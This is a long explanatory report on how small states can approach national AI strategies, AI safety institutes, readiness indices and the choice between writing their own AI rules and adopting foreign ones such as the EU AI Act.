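# National AI Strategy in Small States and the Role of AI Safety Institutes

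## What small states, national AI strategies and AI safety institutes are

A national AI strategy is a document in which a government sets its aims for artificial intelligence (AI) and assigns tasks, deadlines and funding. An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI systems, studies their risks and advises the state. The first institutes appeared in the United Kingdom and the United States in 2023, and other governments have since had to decide whether to create their own. The decision is harder for small states than for large ones because they have few specialists, a small home market, little bargaining power over foreign technology companies and no domestic company that builds the most capable models.

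### Small states

Organisations disagree about which countries are small. The most common dividing line is a population of 1.5 million, which the World Bank uses for a formal list of 40 countries that includes Tuvalu, Malta, Iceland and Estonia. When the Bank changed its method and source for population estimates, Bahrain left the list and Trinidad and Tobago joined it, according to the World Bank's *Small States and Small States Forum Members* (2024). In the World Bank's *Small States Update* (2025), Bank staff said they would use "small states", without capitals, more broadly, for the 50 members of a discussion group called the Small States Forum. The members are the 40 countries under the line and ten somewhat larger ones with similar development problems, including Jamaica, Namibia and Qatar.

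The Commonwealth, an association of countries mostly with historical ties to Britain, uses the same 1.5 million threshold but makes exceptions. The Commonwealth Secretariat's *Small States Digest* also counts Botswana, Jamaica, Lesotho, Namibia and Papua New Guinea as small because they share many characteristics with the smaller members. Papua New Guinea has around ten million people, and the World Bank leaves it out of both its groups. The Commonwealth currently counts 33 of its 56 members as small.

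The largest and loosest grouping is the Forum of Small States, which Singapore, Barbados and Cabo Verde founded in New York in 1992 as an informal caucus at the United Nations (UN). It now has 108 members, more than half of all UN member states, and Singapore has chaired it from the start, according to *Small States*, a page of Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Forum meets several times a year and has further chapters in Geneva, Vienna and London. Its members vary widely in population. Micronesia, with roughly 100,000 people, and Zambia, with around 20 million, both sent ambassadors on a Forum study tour that the ministry announced in *Visit to Singapore by Permanent Representatives to the United Nations* (2026). In 2023, 55 members formed a Small States Group to negotiate together for middle-ground positions while larger powers disagreed over a UN agreement on the future of international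 cooperation.

In October 2022 the Forum gained a digital branch, Digital FOSS, where small states' digital policy officials compare problems. They soon began discussing AI, and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which promotes and regulates the country's digital economy, later worked with Rwanda's technology ministry to compile a guide for members, IMDA's *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024).

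For AI policy, the looser sense of "small state" is more useful. A strict limit of 1.5 million people would exclude Singapore, which has about six million and is the only country usually described as small that belongs in its own right to the international group of AI safety institutes. A strict limit would also suggest that a country's problems change at a particular population size. Even the organisations that set the limit don't seem to believe this, since they make exceptions to it.

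Small states can also be rich. StatisticsTimes' *Projected GDP per capita Ranking* (2025), which uses International Monetary Fund figures, ranks Liechtenstein first in the world. Luxembourg is second at market exchange rates, and Singapore is second when the figures are adjusted for price differences between countries. Iceland's GDP per capita is about $107,000 in 2026, compared with Germany's $66,000.

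Small states can be well run, too. Singapore came first in the 2026 edition of the Chandler Good Government Index, a ranking of government capability, according to finews.asia's *Singapore tops global governance index*. Iceland came 19th of 133 countries, two places above the United Kingdom, according to PR Newswire's *Global Governance Performance Hits Five-Year High, But Fiscal Pressures Remain* (2026). The index has a Singaporean publisher, but the World Bank's governance indicators, which draw on 35 sources of survey and expert opinion, also rank Singapore highly. They placed it fifth of 215 for control of corruption in 2025, according to *Worldwide Governance Indicators* from CPIB, the country's anti-corruption bureau.

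Comoros and Kiribati are in a very different position, and advice for "small states" in general has to cover them as well as Iceland. The whole group lacks scale. The members of Digital FOSS told IMDA that they were short of funding, data and expertise, and that their home markets were too small for economies of scale or for much of a voice in how AI develops abroad. Estonia, one of the richer and more digitally advanced among them, similarly said in its own contribution that small states often have neither high-performance computing nor leading-edge research.

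### National AI strategies

Estonia's third AI strategy covers 2024 to 2026 and, according to IMDA's summary, concentrates on skills. The government planned a master's programme in data science and AI, more doctoral scholarships, and training for a tenth of public employees each year. Alongside the strategy, the economics ministry has been preparing a wider literacy programme. By 2030, the programme aims for 80 per cent of the population to have elementary AI and data skills, and for AI to be in use across the whole public sector and three quarters of the private sector. Other governments' strategies commonly also cover computing power, access to data, research funding, support for companies and the use of AI in public services. The better ones name a responsible ministry and a budget for each item.

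People often confuse national AI strategies with laws, sets of principles and regulators. A law binds those it covers, and courts or officials can enforce it. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the companies that develop and use AI, and it applies in Estonia whatever the Estonian strategy contains. A set of principles states values that governments or companies agree to respect, usually without deadlines, money or penalties. The best known are the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. When ministers from the Global Partnership on AI met in New Delhi in February 2026, they cited those principles as the basis for their aim of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI (GPAI, 2026). A regulator is an organisation with legal powers to demand information, investigate and impose penalties.

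A government may use its national AI strategy to announce a law, endorse principles or promise a regulator. Publishing the strategy does not by itself enact the law, create the regulator or require companies to do anything.

### Frontier and open-weight models

Most of what governments now plan for depends on general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots and automated assistants. Developers train a model by running it on enormous quantities of text and other data and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it predicts and responds well. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. Each run takes far less computing power than training, but the total grows with use.

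A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers usually keep the weights private and sell access over the internet. A ministry that uses such a model sends its questions to the company's servers, and the company sets the price and can change or withdraw the service. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable machines can download a copy and run it locally, and nobody abroad can switch that copy off. But the ministry must find the hardware and engineers itself, and it still relies on the original developer, or a similar one, for the next version.

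Nearly all frontier developers are in the United States and China, in part because few companies can assemble the capital, electricity and specialist staff that training a frontier model takes. The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for models whose training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second, about the peak rate of the Nvidia chips that developers bought in large numbers in 2023 and 2024, would need more than 300 years to do that many. Developers finish in months by running many thousands of chips together. Georgia Adamson and her colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, observed in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) that almost all the developers above the EU's threshold were American. The United States and China are producer states, meaning states that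 host frontier developers. Practically every other country is to some degree a dependent state, relying on models that others have trained. This is true of Germany as well as Tuvalu, though Germany is better placed to bargain.

### What an AI safety institute does

A government that depends on these companies has trouble getting reliable information about AI, because the companies know most about what their models can do and also have an interest in selling them. AI safety institutes are an attempt to give the state some expertise of its own. *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, quotes the British institute's mission, which was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

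CSIS divides an institute's work into research, testing and guidance, and expects each to inform the others. Testing is the most distinctive. In an evaluation, or structured test, testers give a model tasks related to a particular danger, such as helping with a cyberattack or with the misuse of chemistry or biology, and measure how far it gets. Researchers then try to improve the tests, and the institute turns what it has learned into advice for ministers, companies and other testers. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, by Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warned that existing tests could not settle whether a system might act on its own in unexpected ways, and that nobody knew how well test results carried over to the real world.

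An institute usually cannot license a model, ban it or fine its developer, and often cannot require access to the model. In 2024 the director of the American institute said that all the leading frontier developers had committed to work with it on testing, but these commitments were voluntary. Testers who can only send a model questions and read its answers learn less than testers who can inspect its internal workings, and *AI Safety Institutes* suggests that thorough evaluation may need this fuller access. The EU is the main exception to these limits. Its AI Office contains a safety unit that does an institute's work, but the Office is also a regulator and can demand information from developers and apply sanctions under the AI Act.

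CSIS compares institutes to the American road-safety agency that crash-tests new cars and gives them star ratings. The comparison helps show what institutes might become, but it overstates what they can do now. Crash testers follow settled procedures, while AI testers are still agreeing on theirs. The road-safety agency can also order recalls, which institutes currently cannot do.

The word "safety" can also mislead. CSIS uses it narrowly, for the risks of systems at or beyond the current state of the art. On that definition, if a simple scoring program wrongly refuses a citizen a benefit, the citizen needs a court or a data-protection authority, and a safety institute is of little help. Singapore's institute, a university centre that works with IMDA, has a broader remit. It also studies topics such as emotional dependence on AI, according to Singapore AISI's *About Us*.

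### The International Network

The British and American governments announced the first two institutes in November 2023, at Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Japan, Singapore and the EU followed early in 2024, and Canada and South Korea announced plans for their own. Commentators began to speak of a "Bletchley effect" (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety.

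The group that grew out of the Seoul statement first met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 and published a mission statement as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya had not signed in Seoul, while Germany and Italy, which had, took part only through the EU. Membership was unchanged in July 2026, when the Network met again in Seoul and completed its first good-practice guidance for outside evaluators, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

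No member of the Network has fewer than 1.5 million people. Estonia, Malta and Cyprus have an indirect voice through the EU, while Iceland, Barbados and Fiji have none. It is unclear how a small state would join. At its launch the Network had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions, and Adan and colleagues thought it was better regarded as a gathering than an organisation.

The Network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science in early December 2025. The UK government's press release of 9 December, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, says members confirmed the change at a meeting in San Diego the week before. Britain became the Network's coordinator at the same time. Some accounts date the new name to February 2026, probably because NIST, the American standards agency,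 announced the Network's first list of agreed testing practices on 13 February in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

The official reason for renaming the Network was a renewed focus on the science of measurement, to keep pace with the technology. The trade news service MLex ran the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). By then the British body had become the AI Security Institute and the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US commerce secretary had instructed the American center to work on security and voluntary industry standards. The Network seems to have followed its two founding institutes in dropping "safety" from its name, though that reason does not appear in the British release.

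China has never been a member. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a separate body there, the World AI Cooperation Organization, to promote international cooperation and the global governance of AI in general. Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) reports that Ethiopia was among them. A dependent state may therefore have to consider which producer state it associates with, as well as whose models it buys.

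### The decisions a small government faces

The choices come in a rough order, because each one narrows the next. A government must first judge what its population, economy and civil service allow. It can then decide whether to write its own rules for AI or adopt foreign ones, and draw up a strategy that its officials can carry out. Most of that strategy will require AI models and the computing power to run them, so the government must secure access to both. It should settle these matters before deciding whether to have its own safety institute, share one with its neighbours or do without. Whatever it decides, it will need warning of new capabilities and dangers, which companies and governments in larger states will usually learn about first.

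## Assessing what a country's size, economy and institutions allow

Luxembourg and Singapore are rich despite their size, and Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2004) report in *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries* that population alone explains little about why some economies grow faster than others. Size matters more for governing. A small population raises the cost of each public body per taxpayer, leaves fewer people to run it, and gives the government little bargaining power with foreign companies.

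### Fixed costs and small markets

Some government costs hardly vary with population. A law on automated decisions, for example, takes about as much work to draft in Malta as in Italy. Alesina and colleagues find such fixed costs in courts, embassies, defence and financial systems, where each taxpayer pays less as the number of taxpayers grows. Two of the same researchers had found earlier that government spending takes up a larger share of the economy in countries with fewer people.

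A small country can't simply copy a large one's organisation chart, because it has fewer people to share the cost. Suppose a government AI unit costs $10 million a year, whatever the country's population. That is about $0.14 a head in a country of 70 million people, $1.67 in one of 6 million and $20 in one of 500,000. Five such units would cost the smallest country $100 a head each year.

The burden also depends on income. If the 500,000 people produce $100,000 each a year, roughly as Icelanders do, the unit costs 0.02 per cent of national income. If they produce $2,000 each, it costs 1 per cent, which is far too much for a single office. Ten countries of 500,000 could split the bill and pay $2 a head, provided they agreed on whose problems the unit should tackle first. A large partner might cover most of the cost, but Alesina and colleagues note that in military alliances the larger ally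 may extract compensation, directly or indirectly. Governments can also use some work without paying for it, as Fiji can with published British test results.

The calculation also assumes that money is enough to set up the unit. To staff it with forty specialists, a country of 500,000 must find one for every 12,500 residents. A country of 70 million would have to employ 5,600 specialists to match that proportion.

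Open trade reduces the disadvantage of a small home market. In the model that Alesina and colleagues use, *S* is a country's share of the world's population and *ω* measures how freely goods cross borders, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (no barriers). A producer sells to the whole home market and to a foreign market reduced by trade barriers, so its effective market is *S* + (1 − *S*)*ω*. This equals *S* when *ω* is 0, but rises to 1 for every country when *ω* is 1, so size then makes no difference. If one country has 0.01 per cent of the world's people, about Fiji's share, and another has 5 per cent, the larger country's effective market is only 5 per cent bigger at *ω* = 0.5 but almost six times as big at *ω* = 0.01.

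A software company in a small state can therefore do well by selling abroad, and its government can buy AI services from anywhere. But openness doesn't lower the cost of a regulator, which a country can't export. The model also assumes the same barriers between all countries, whereas a government that restricts exports of advanced technology can choose which countries to restrict.

In *Resilience Building in Vulnerable Small States*, the Maltese economist Lino Briguglio argues that foreign shocks hit small states hard because they typically depend on a few exports and on strategic imports such as fuel and food. Many are prosperous anyway, which he calls "the Singapore paradox". He explains it by separating vulnerability, which comes with a small open economy, from resilience, which a government can build through good policy. A foreign AI model becomes another strategic import when a ministry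 runs public services on it. The ministry can't do much about the dependence, but it can keep a second supplier and a way to run those services by hand.

Suppliers have fixed costs too. Suppose a country writes an unusual rule for AI products, and compliance costs a foreign company $1 million. The company must recover $2 per resident in a country of 500,000, but less than two cents per resident in a country of 70 million. It may stay out of the smaller market, so a small country's regulator has to take a threat to do so seriously more often than a large country's does.

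Small states face pressure from governments as well as companies. *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, cites China's dispute with Lithuania in 2022 and the cyberattack on Estonia in 2007. It also quotes a developer in the region who wondered what would happen if Western powers turned their models off. It proposes that small states protect themselves by hosting things that larger powers need. Singapore has more than 70 data centres and over 25 undersea cables, and Amazon's cloud business is investing another S$12 billion there by 2028. These figures show that Singapore is valuable to technology companies, but not that hosting has ever stopped a larger power from coercing a small one, and most small states have no comparable asset.

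### Too few people and too little data

A small state needs most of the same kinds of specialist as a large one, but fewer of each. *Small States and Bureaucracy* (Randma-Liiv, 2002) reviews research on this in states of under two million people. Training specialists at home is expensive because each course has so few students, and trained specialists have few colleagues to learn from. Officials end up with several jobs at once. An official with expertise in one field, such as law or finance, is likely to put that field ahead of the rest of the job.

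Small civil services are also less likely to have separate staff for planning, inspection and guidance, so officials usually do this work alongside other duties. This is difficult for AI policy because inspection and guidance are most of what a regulator does.

Much then depends on individuals. When a ministry creates its first post in a specialist field, nobody there may know enough to write the job description, so the new recruit decides what the job is. Managers may create a unit because a qualified person is available, and the unit may collapse when that person leaves. For this reason, Randma-Liiv warns against copying the structures of large states, where the neat division of posts depends on always being able to find a replacement. A country with three people who understand AI evaluation can't count on finding one.

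In a small state, it is hard to keep public bodies independent even when there are enough staff. A government that wants one body to promote AI, another to regulate it and a third to audit the government's own use of it needs three groups of people who can say no to one another. Those people may have personal ties to each other or to the people they regulate, and an inspector may have to fine a relative's employer. Bossaert (2019) describes small ministries in Luxembourg where people often know each other personally, and cites research finding that officials in small states deal with the public as neighbours, relatives and friends.

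Being close to larger countries eases the shortage of specialists for some small states. The anthropologist Burton Benedict, whose work Randma-Liiv uses, distinguished small states from small societies. He did not count Luxembourg or Monaco as small societies, because both are so closely tied to their neighbours. Luxembourg can recruit from three countries within commuting distance, while Kiribati has to persuade specialists to move to the middle of the Pacific.

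A small population also produces little data. A disease that affects one person in 10,000 gives a health service 7,000 cases to study in a country of 70 million and 50 in a country of 500,000. A language with few speakers gives developers little training text and few customers. Bhutan's GovTech Agency told IMDA that it was itself developing a language model for the national language. Barbados and the Bahamas, where people speak English, avoid most of that problem, though a model fluent in English may still lack information about Barbadian law.

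### What smallness makes easier

The defining principle of the Island Digital Futures Institute, a research body in the Maldives, is "Treat smallness as a condition to design for". A respectable body of scholarship supports that approach. The political scientist Peter Katzenstein compared seven small European states with five large industrial ones in a 1985 book. Looking back on it in *Small States and Small States Revisited*, Katzenstein (2003) remarked that all the important political players in a small country could easily attend the same party in the capital.

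Katzenstein did not think that small size alone made countries cooperative. Austria, Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland were no larger between the wars, when domestic conflict was intense. In his account, they became cooperative when people saw their country as vulnerable and developed an ideology of social partnership. Their governments opened the economy to trade, compensated those who lost by it and adjusted industry step by step. Katzenstein studied only countries that had entered world markets early, and he left out Finland, Ireland and the small states of East and Southeast Asia. He later granted that more cases would have strengthened part of his causal argument. His findings give the government of a small state reason to bring employers, unions and ministries together over AI, but they don't show that the same approach would work in a country like Solomon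 Islands.

According to a *Guest editorial* published by the University of Malta, small states can make up for thin formal capacity through personal networks and short lines of communication. The editorial draws mainly on the 2015 migration crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, and describes the research as limited. In *Small states as poster children of robust governance*, Randma-Liiv and Sarapuu (2025) count officials with several jobs among the reasons small states cope well with turbulence. In 2002, Randma-Liiv had listed the same feature among small states' administrative problems. Both judgements seem right, because an official who covers three fields can quickly move effort between them but can't attend to all three when they become urgent at the same time.

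Digital records are another possible advantage. Estonian agencies exchange data between public registers through a common system, X-Road, so an AI service can draw on records that are already compatible. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) of Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, gave Estonia 99.6 out of 100 for public-sector adoption in their Government AI Readiness Index, the highest of 195 countries. A small state has fewer agencies to connect, which presumably helps. But France, with about fifty times the population, scored 97.2, so a large country can do nearly as well.

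A country with one health ministry and a handful of hospitals should also be able to pilot a system nationwide before a larger country has chosen its test regions, though the evidence for faster pilots is mostly anecdotal. The benefits of diplomatic neutrality are better documented in one country, Singapore, which hosts both American and Chinese technology companies, including Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Huawei. RSIS attributes this partly to Singapore's refusal to choose sides.

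Some of these advantages may not carry over to poor small states. Short lines of command help only if the officials in charge know the subject. A study of small Commonwealth states that Randma-Liiv cites found that development followed where key officials had expertise, and that stagnation was likely where they lacked it. Neutrality brings little benefit to a country where neither side's companies want to invest. A donor-funded pilot can be quick to start but impossible to keep going. Sebastian Bastian, the Bahamian innovation minister, said at the United Nations in September 2026 that the question was whether small states could obtain the technology, adapt it locally and rely on it when they needed it most (The Tribune, *Bastian*, 2026).

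Registers and online services are the easiest of these advantages for other countries to adopt. Cabo Verde scores 66.6 for public-sector adoption, level with Iceland, and Bhutan scores 73.1, although both are far poorer than Iceland. Barbados, which is richer than Cabo Verde and Bhutan, scores 6.2.

### How organisations measure readiness

One of two widely used instruments is the Readiness Assessment Methodology, which UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, published in 2023 to help governments apply its recommendation on the ethics of AI. A team in the country answers a long questionnaire, with numbers and written explanations, about law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure. After consulting officials, companies and civil society, the team produces a country report with recommendations. UNESCO does not rank countries by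 their answers. The exercise is a useful diagnosis for a small government, but it also takes up the time of its few officials.

Oxford Insights ranks countries by how far their governments can harness AI to benefit the public. Iida and colleagues assess this using 69 indicators grouped under six headings: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public-sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. The current edition, for 2025, was published in January 2026 and replaced a December version that contained incorrect scores. These are the ranks of eleven countries, with their scores out of 100 under four of the headings.

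| Country | World rank | Policy capacity | AI infrastructure | Governance | Public-sector adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 7 | 85.0 | 74.5 | 78.3 | 92.5 |
| Estonia | 21 | 96.0 | 54.3 | 90.0 | 99.6 |
| Malta | 39 | 77.0 | 52.3 | 87.8 | 66.6 |
| Iceland | 44 | 77.0 | 58.4 | 65.3 | 66.6 |
| Mauritius | 67 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 72.5 | 65.6 |
| Rwanda | 74 | 73.0 | 33.9 | 78.8 | 53.6 |
| Jamaica | 99 | 50.0 | 41.1 | 64.5 | 34.6 |
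| Fiji | 108 | 15.5 | 38.2 | 27.3 | 65.9 |
| Barbados | 155 | 15.5 | 34.9 | 40.8 | 6.2 |
| Tuvalu | 169 | 0.0 | 39.5 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Sierra Leone | 175 | 27.5 | 25.6 | 15.9 | 15.3 |

Some of these scores are hard to take at face value. Switzerland scores 39 for policy capacity, while Serbia and Egypt both score 100. Switzerland probably scores lower because it has fewer of the AI policy documents that earn points, since the Swiss state is surely not that much worse at making policy. Türkiye scores 77 on the same measure, although Iida and colleagues report that it has not fulfilled strategy commitments from several years ago. They also found that 13 governments in sub-Saharan Africa had promised in their strategies to monitor AI risks, but only four had set out a detailed method for assessing them.

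The smallest countries are also hard to assess because there is often little to measure. According to *Data Critique*, a page from a University of California project, the 2024 edition of the Oxford Insights index left out Dominica, Micronesia, Monaco, Nauru, Palau and Tuvalu because each had data for fewer than half of the indicators. All six now have ranks. Tuvalu's zero for policy capacity shows only that Oxford Insights found nothing to credit there.

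Albayaydh and Flechais (2026) extend this objection in *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth*, which examines a widely used model for scoring national cybersecurity. Its assessors rely on workshops with officials, companies and civil-society groups, and a country can earn credit for running an awareness campaign whether or not the public understood it. They argue that AI indices work in much the same way, and cite a comparison of seven AI-readiness indices that found an average correlation of only 33 to 47 per cent. Their fieldwork concerns smart-home devices in Jordan, so it is indirect evidence about AI policy. The weak agreement between indices is more troubling, because a government's ranking could change considerably depending on which index it chose.

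Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) state that the scores in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* cover what governments provide on paper and do not estimate enforcement or results. They note that carrying out a policy takes staff who can test a system before the state buys it, monitor it afterwards and decide when to retire it, along with funding that continues after the policy is announced. The *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026), which examines how public servants use AI, reports uneven progress from strategy to daily practice.

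The indices are still useful. Jamaica can use the scores under separate headings to find a country of similar size that is doing better at online services, and the indicators on infrastructure and service delivery measure more than documents. But a staff list is a better guide than a rank for deciding what to take on. For each proposed task, a ministry can write down who will do it, who will take over if that person resigns, and how it will be funded in the third year. If any of these is left blank, the task is beyond the country's present capacity, even if the country scores well.

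### Iceland, Fiji and Sierra Leone

Iceland is rich and well run, and has about 400,000 people. The $10 million unit would cost about $25 per person, which the country could afford without much trouble. It would struggle, however, to hire the staff without leaving the university, the banks and other ministries short of people. Iceland can probably sustain a small AI team inside an existing ministry or regulator, with two people able to cover each field, and steady funding for text and speech data in Icelandic. It can also test systems before public agencies buy them, at least for the most important uses. Separate organisations for promotion, regulation and technical testing would compete for the same few dozen people, and one or two of them would lack the staff to do their work.

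Fiji is a middle-income island state of about 900,000 people that plans to publish its first national AI strategy in 2027. Spending $10 million would come to about $11 a person, less than in Iceland, but Fijian incomes are much lower. Oxford Insights rates the government's delivery of online services about as highly as Iceland's, so Fiji could realistically add AI to a few of those services. It could also realistically run one coordinating office with a modest permanent budget. Anything larger would be precarious because skilled workers emigrate, a problem across the small Pacific islands, and because a cyclone can divert both money and officials.

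Fiji has a regional option that Iceland may need less. Eight financial regulators, including those of Fiji, Samoa, Tonga and Vanuatu, already take part in a joint scheme that lets companies test new financial products under supervision. Iida and colleagues suggest extending it to AI. The participants would have to bring in technical expertise that financial regulators don't usually have, but they could build on their existing cooperation. Fiji can't sustain its own laboratory for testing advanced models or make foreign suppliers follow product rules unique to Fiji.

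Sierra Leone, which contributed to IMDA's playbook for small states, has more than eight million people, more than Singapore. The unit would cost it little more than $1 per person, about a twentieth of Iceland's figure, but Sierra Leone is much less able to afford it. Low income and weak institutions limit it more than population does. It scores higher than Fiji for policy capacity but less than a quarter of Fiji's score for public-sector adoption, which suggests that its planning is further along than its use of AI in public services.

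One or two named officials with the authority to stop a bad purchase would be a sensible start. They could use a short set of buying rules borrowed from another government, and support a single AI service in health or farming if a donor commits to the running costs as well as the launch. A broad AI law with licences and inspections would need staff the state can't spare, as would a safety institute. A national computing centre would also need engineers and reliable electricity. Governments are tempted to promise such things because donors use capacity scores to decide where their money goes, as Albayaydh and Flechais point out. A longer strategy might well bring in funds, but the work would fall to the same few officials.

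## Choosing between a national framework and a foreign one

Once a government knows how many people it can assign to AI, it can decide whose rules they will apply. It can write a full framework of its own, regulate a few uses, copy a foreign law, accept foreign standards and certificates, join a regional scheme or rely on the law it already has. Most governments will need a mixture, because a good source of rules for medical software may not suit welfare payments.

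### What each option costs

A full national framework takes the most work. South Korea's parliament passed one, the AI Basic Act, in December 2024. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a think tank in Washington, explains that developers of "high-impact" systems must file a risk review with the science ministry, whose officials can demand fixes and impose fines of up to 30 million won, about €21,000. This is light by European standards, but the ministry still needs people who can tell a good risk review from a bad one, and it can recruit from a population of about 52 million, far more than a small state has. A bill may also never become law. The Canadian government introduced an AI bill in June 2022, but it lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. The advantages of a full framework are that the country sets its own priorities and companies have a single law to read.

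Narrow rules are much cheaper. A bill before New Zealand's parliament in 2026 would make non-consensual deepfake pornography an offence, and the police and courts could enforce it without a new regulator. A health ministry can likewise set conditions for diagnostic software and leave banks to the financial regulator. These bodies already know their fields, though they may not know much about AI. But narrow rules can fail to cover a harm that nobody anticipated.

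A country that copies a foreign AI law avoids most of the drafting work but still has to do almost all of the enforcement. The EU's AI Act has 113 articles and depends on institutions that Europe already had, including laboratories that certify products and authorities that inspect goods on sale. A country without these institutions must build them or leave parts of the law unenforced. Its officials can, however, consult a growing stock of official guidance and, in time, foreign court rulings.

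A government can also accept another country's approval of a product. Under an arrangement that began in 1998, most goods that are legal to sell in either Australia or New Zealand can be sold in both. For AI, a government could accept diagnostic software that European or American regulators have cleared, or ask suppliers for certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A few officials can run such a scheme if they can check that a certificate is current and withdraw recognition when a product fails. But a tool that works for German patients may work less well for Samoan ones, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers a company's procedures more than the behaviour of a particular model.

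Regional templates let neighbouring states share the work. The African Union endorsed a Continental AI Strategy in 2024, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a guide on AI governance and ethics the same year. UNESCO has worked with Caribbean governments on a policy roadmap. None of the three is binding or comes with a regulator, so each state must still handle enforcement itself. Binding agreements take longer. African Union members adopted a convention on cybersecurity and data protection in 2014, but it did not receive the fifteen ratifications needed to enter into force until 2023.

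In telecommunications, five eastern Caribbean countries, among them Dominica and Grenada, set up a joint authority in 2000 that gives technical advice to a small licensing commission in each country. That arrangement would suit AI well, since scarce specialists would work in one place while each government still made its own legal decisions. It requires a treaty, a shared budget and members willing to pay for work on each other's problems.

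Relying on existing law costs the least at the start. A company that misleads its customers breaks consumer law whether a person or a chatbot wrote the advertisement, and judges already know how to apply that law. For this approach to differ much from doing nothing, somebody still has to find the gaps in existing law, and the privacy and consumer regulators need enough technical knowledge to investigate complaints.

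### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. The effect is *de facto* when companies follow the rules worldwide even though only the EU requires them to, and *de jure* when other governments adopt similar laws.

The *de facto* effect occurs when a company finds it cheaper to apply the European rules everywhere than to run a separate version of its product for Europe. Bradford expects companies to choose the single version when five conditions hold. The EU market must be too large to abandon, the EU must have the capacity to enforce its rules, the rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, whatever they regulate must be unable to move beyond the EU's reach, and separate regional versions of the product must be expensive. Companies' own interests can then produce the *de jure* effect. *EU Digital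 Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) predicts that Guatemalan firms that comply with EU rules on AI in order to export will lobby their government to impose the same rules at home, so that local competitors bear the same cost.

Data protection is the standard example of one jurisdiction's rules spreading to others. In *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, Charles Mok writes that multinational firms extended their compliance with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to other parts of the world, and that many governments then modelled privacy laws on it.

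For AI, the evidence on companies is mixed. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that language-model providers still use the GDPR's terminology, but that only Mistral, a French company, referred explicitly to the AI Act, and then in a supplementary document. The AI Act is mainly about matters other than privacy, so a better indication is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025, while Meta refused. A developer tests a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it anywhere, so a user in Fiji benefits from a test that the developer ran to satisfy EU rules.

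Small states outside the EU can benefit from its AI rules, but that benefit has limits. Developers send their reports of serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and Fiji's government, for example, has no right to see them. Software is also easier to vary by region than cars are. In 2024 Meta withheld image-processing models from users in the EU but released them elsewhere. A small state outside the EU may therefore benefit from safety measures built into a model but miss those in the service around it, such as a complaints procedure or a label on generated content.

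Few governments have copied the EU's AI Act. Bologa found one clear case, Peru, which had two AI laws echoing the EU's and seventeen more bills. Analysts thought Peru lacked the means to enforce them. She counted Canada and Brazil as drafting similar laws. Canada's bill has since lapsed. Brazil's passed the Senate in late 2024 and went to the lower house after industry had weakened parts of it. Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025 that also sorts systems by risk. South Korea borrowed the EU's language of risk and transparency but not its compulsory inspection before launch. The United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand preferred lighter arrangements, and Switzerland chose to amend existing laws to fit a Council of Europe treaty on AI.

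Every country on that list that copied a foreign framework has tens of millions of people. The small states most likely to do the same are those with a special reason, such as Montenegro, which must adopt EU law to join the EU.

Bologa reports two explanations from legal scholars. Ugo Pagallo considers the Act too complicated to copy into another legal system, because it combines product audits, tests of fundamental rights and voluntary codes. Marco Almada and Anca Radu point out that the EU moved before international bodies had agreed on an approach. Mok adds a political explanation, that governments now want their own AI models and companies and see heavy regulation as an obstacle. All three explanations are plausible, but a small state with no prospect of its own frontier company has less reason than Brazil to worry that regulation will hinder one.

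### The EU's delays

The EU has since postponed the most demanding part of its own law, the rules for "high-risk" AI systems. These are systems that companies and governments use for purposes such as recruitment, or as safety components in regulated products. The European Commission proposed amending the Act in November 2025, and the European Parliament voted for the changes on 16 June 2026, according to the Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before most high-risk duties would have begun. Those duties now start in December 2027, and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

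One cause was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act, which spares both the company and the regulator a long argument. According to the October 2026 update of the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest.

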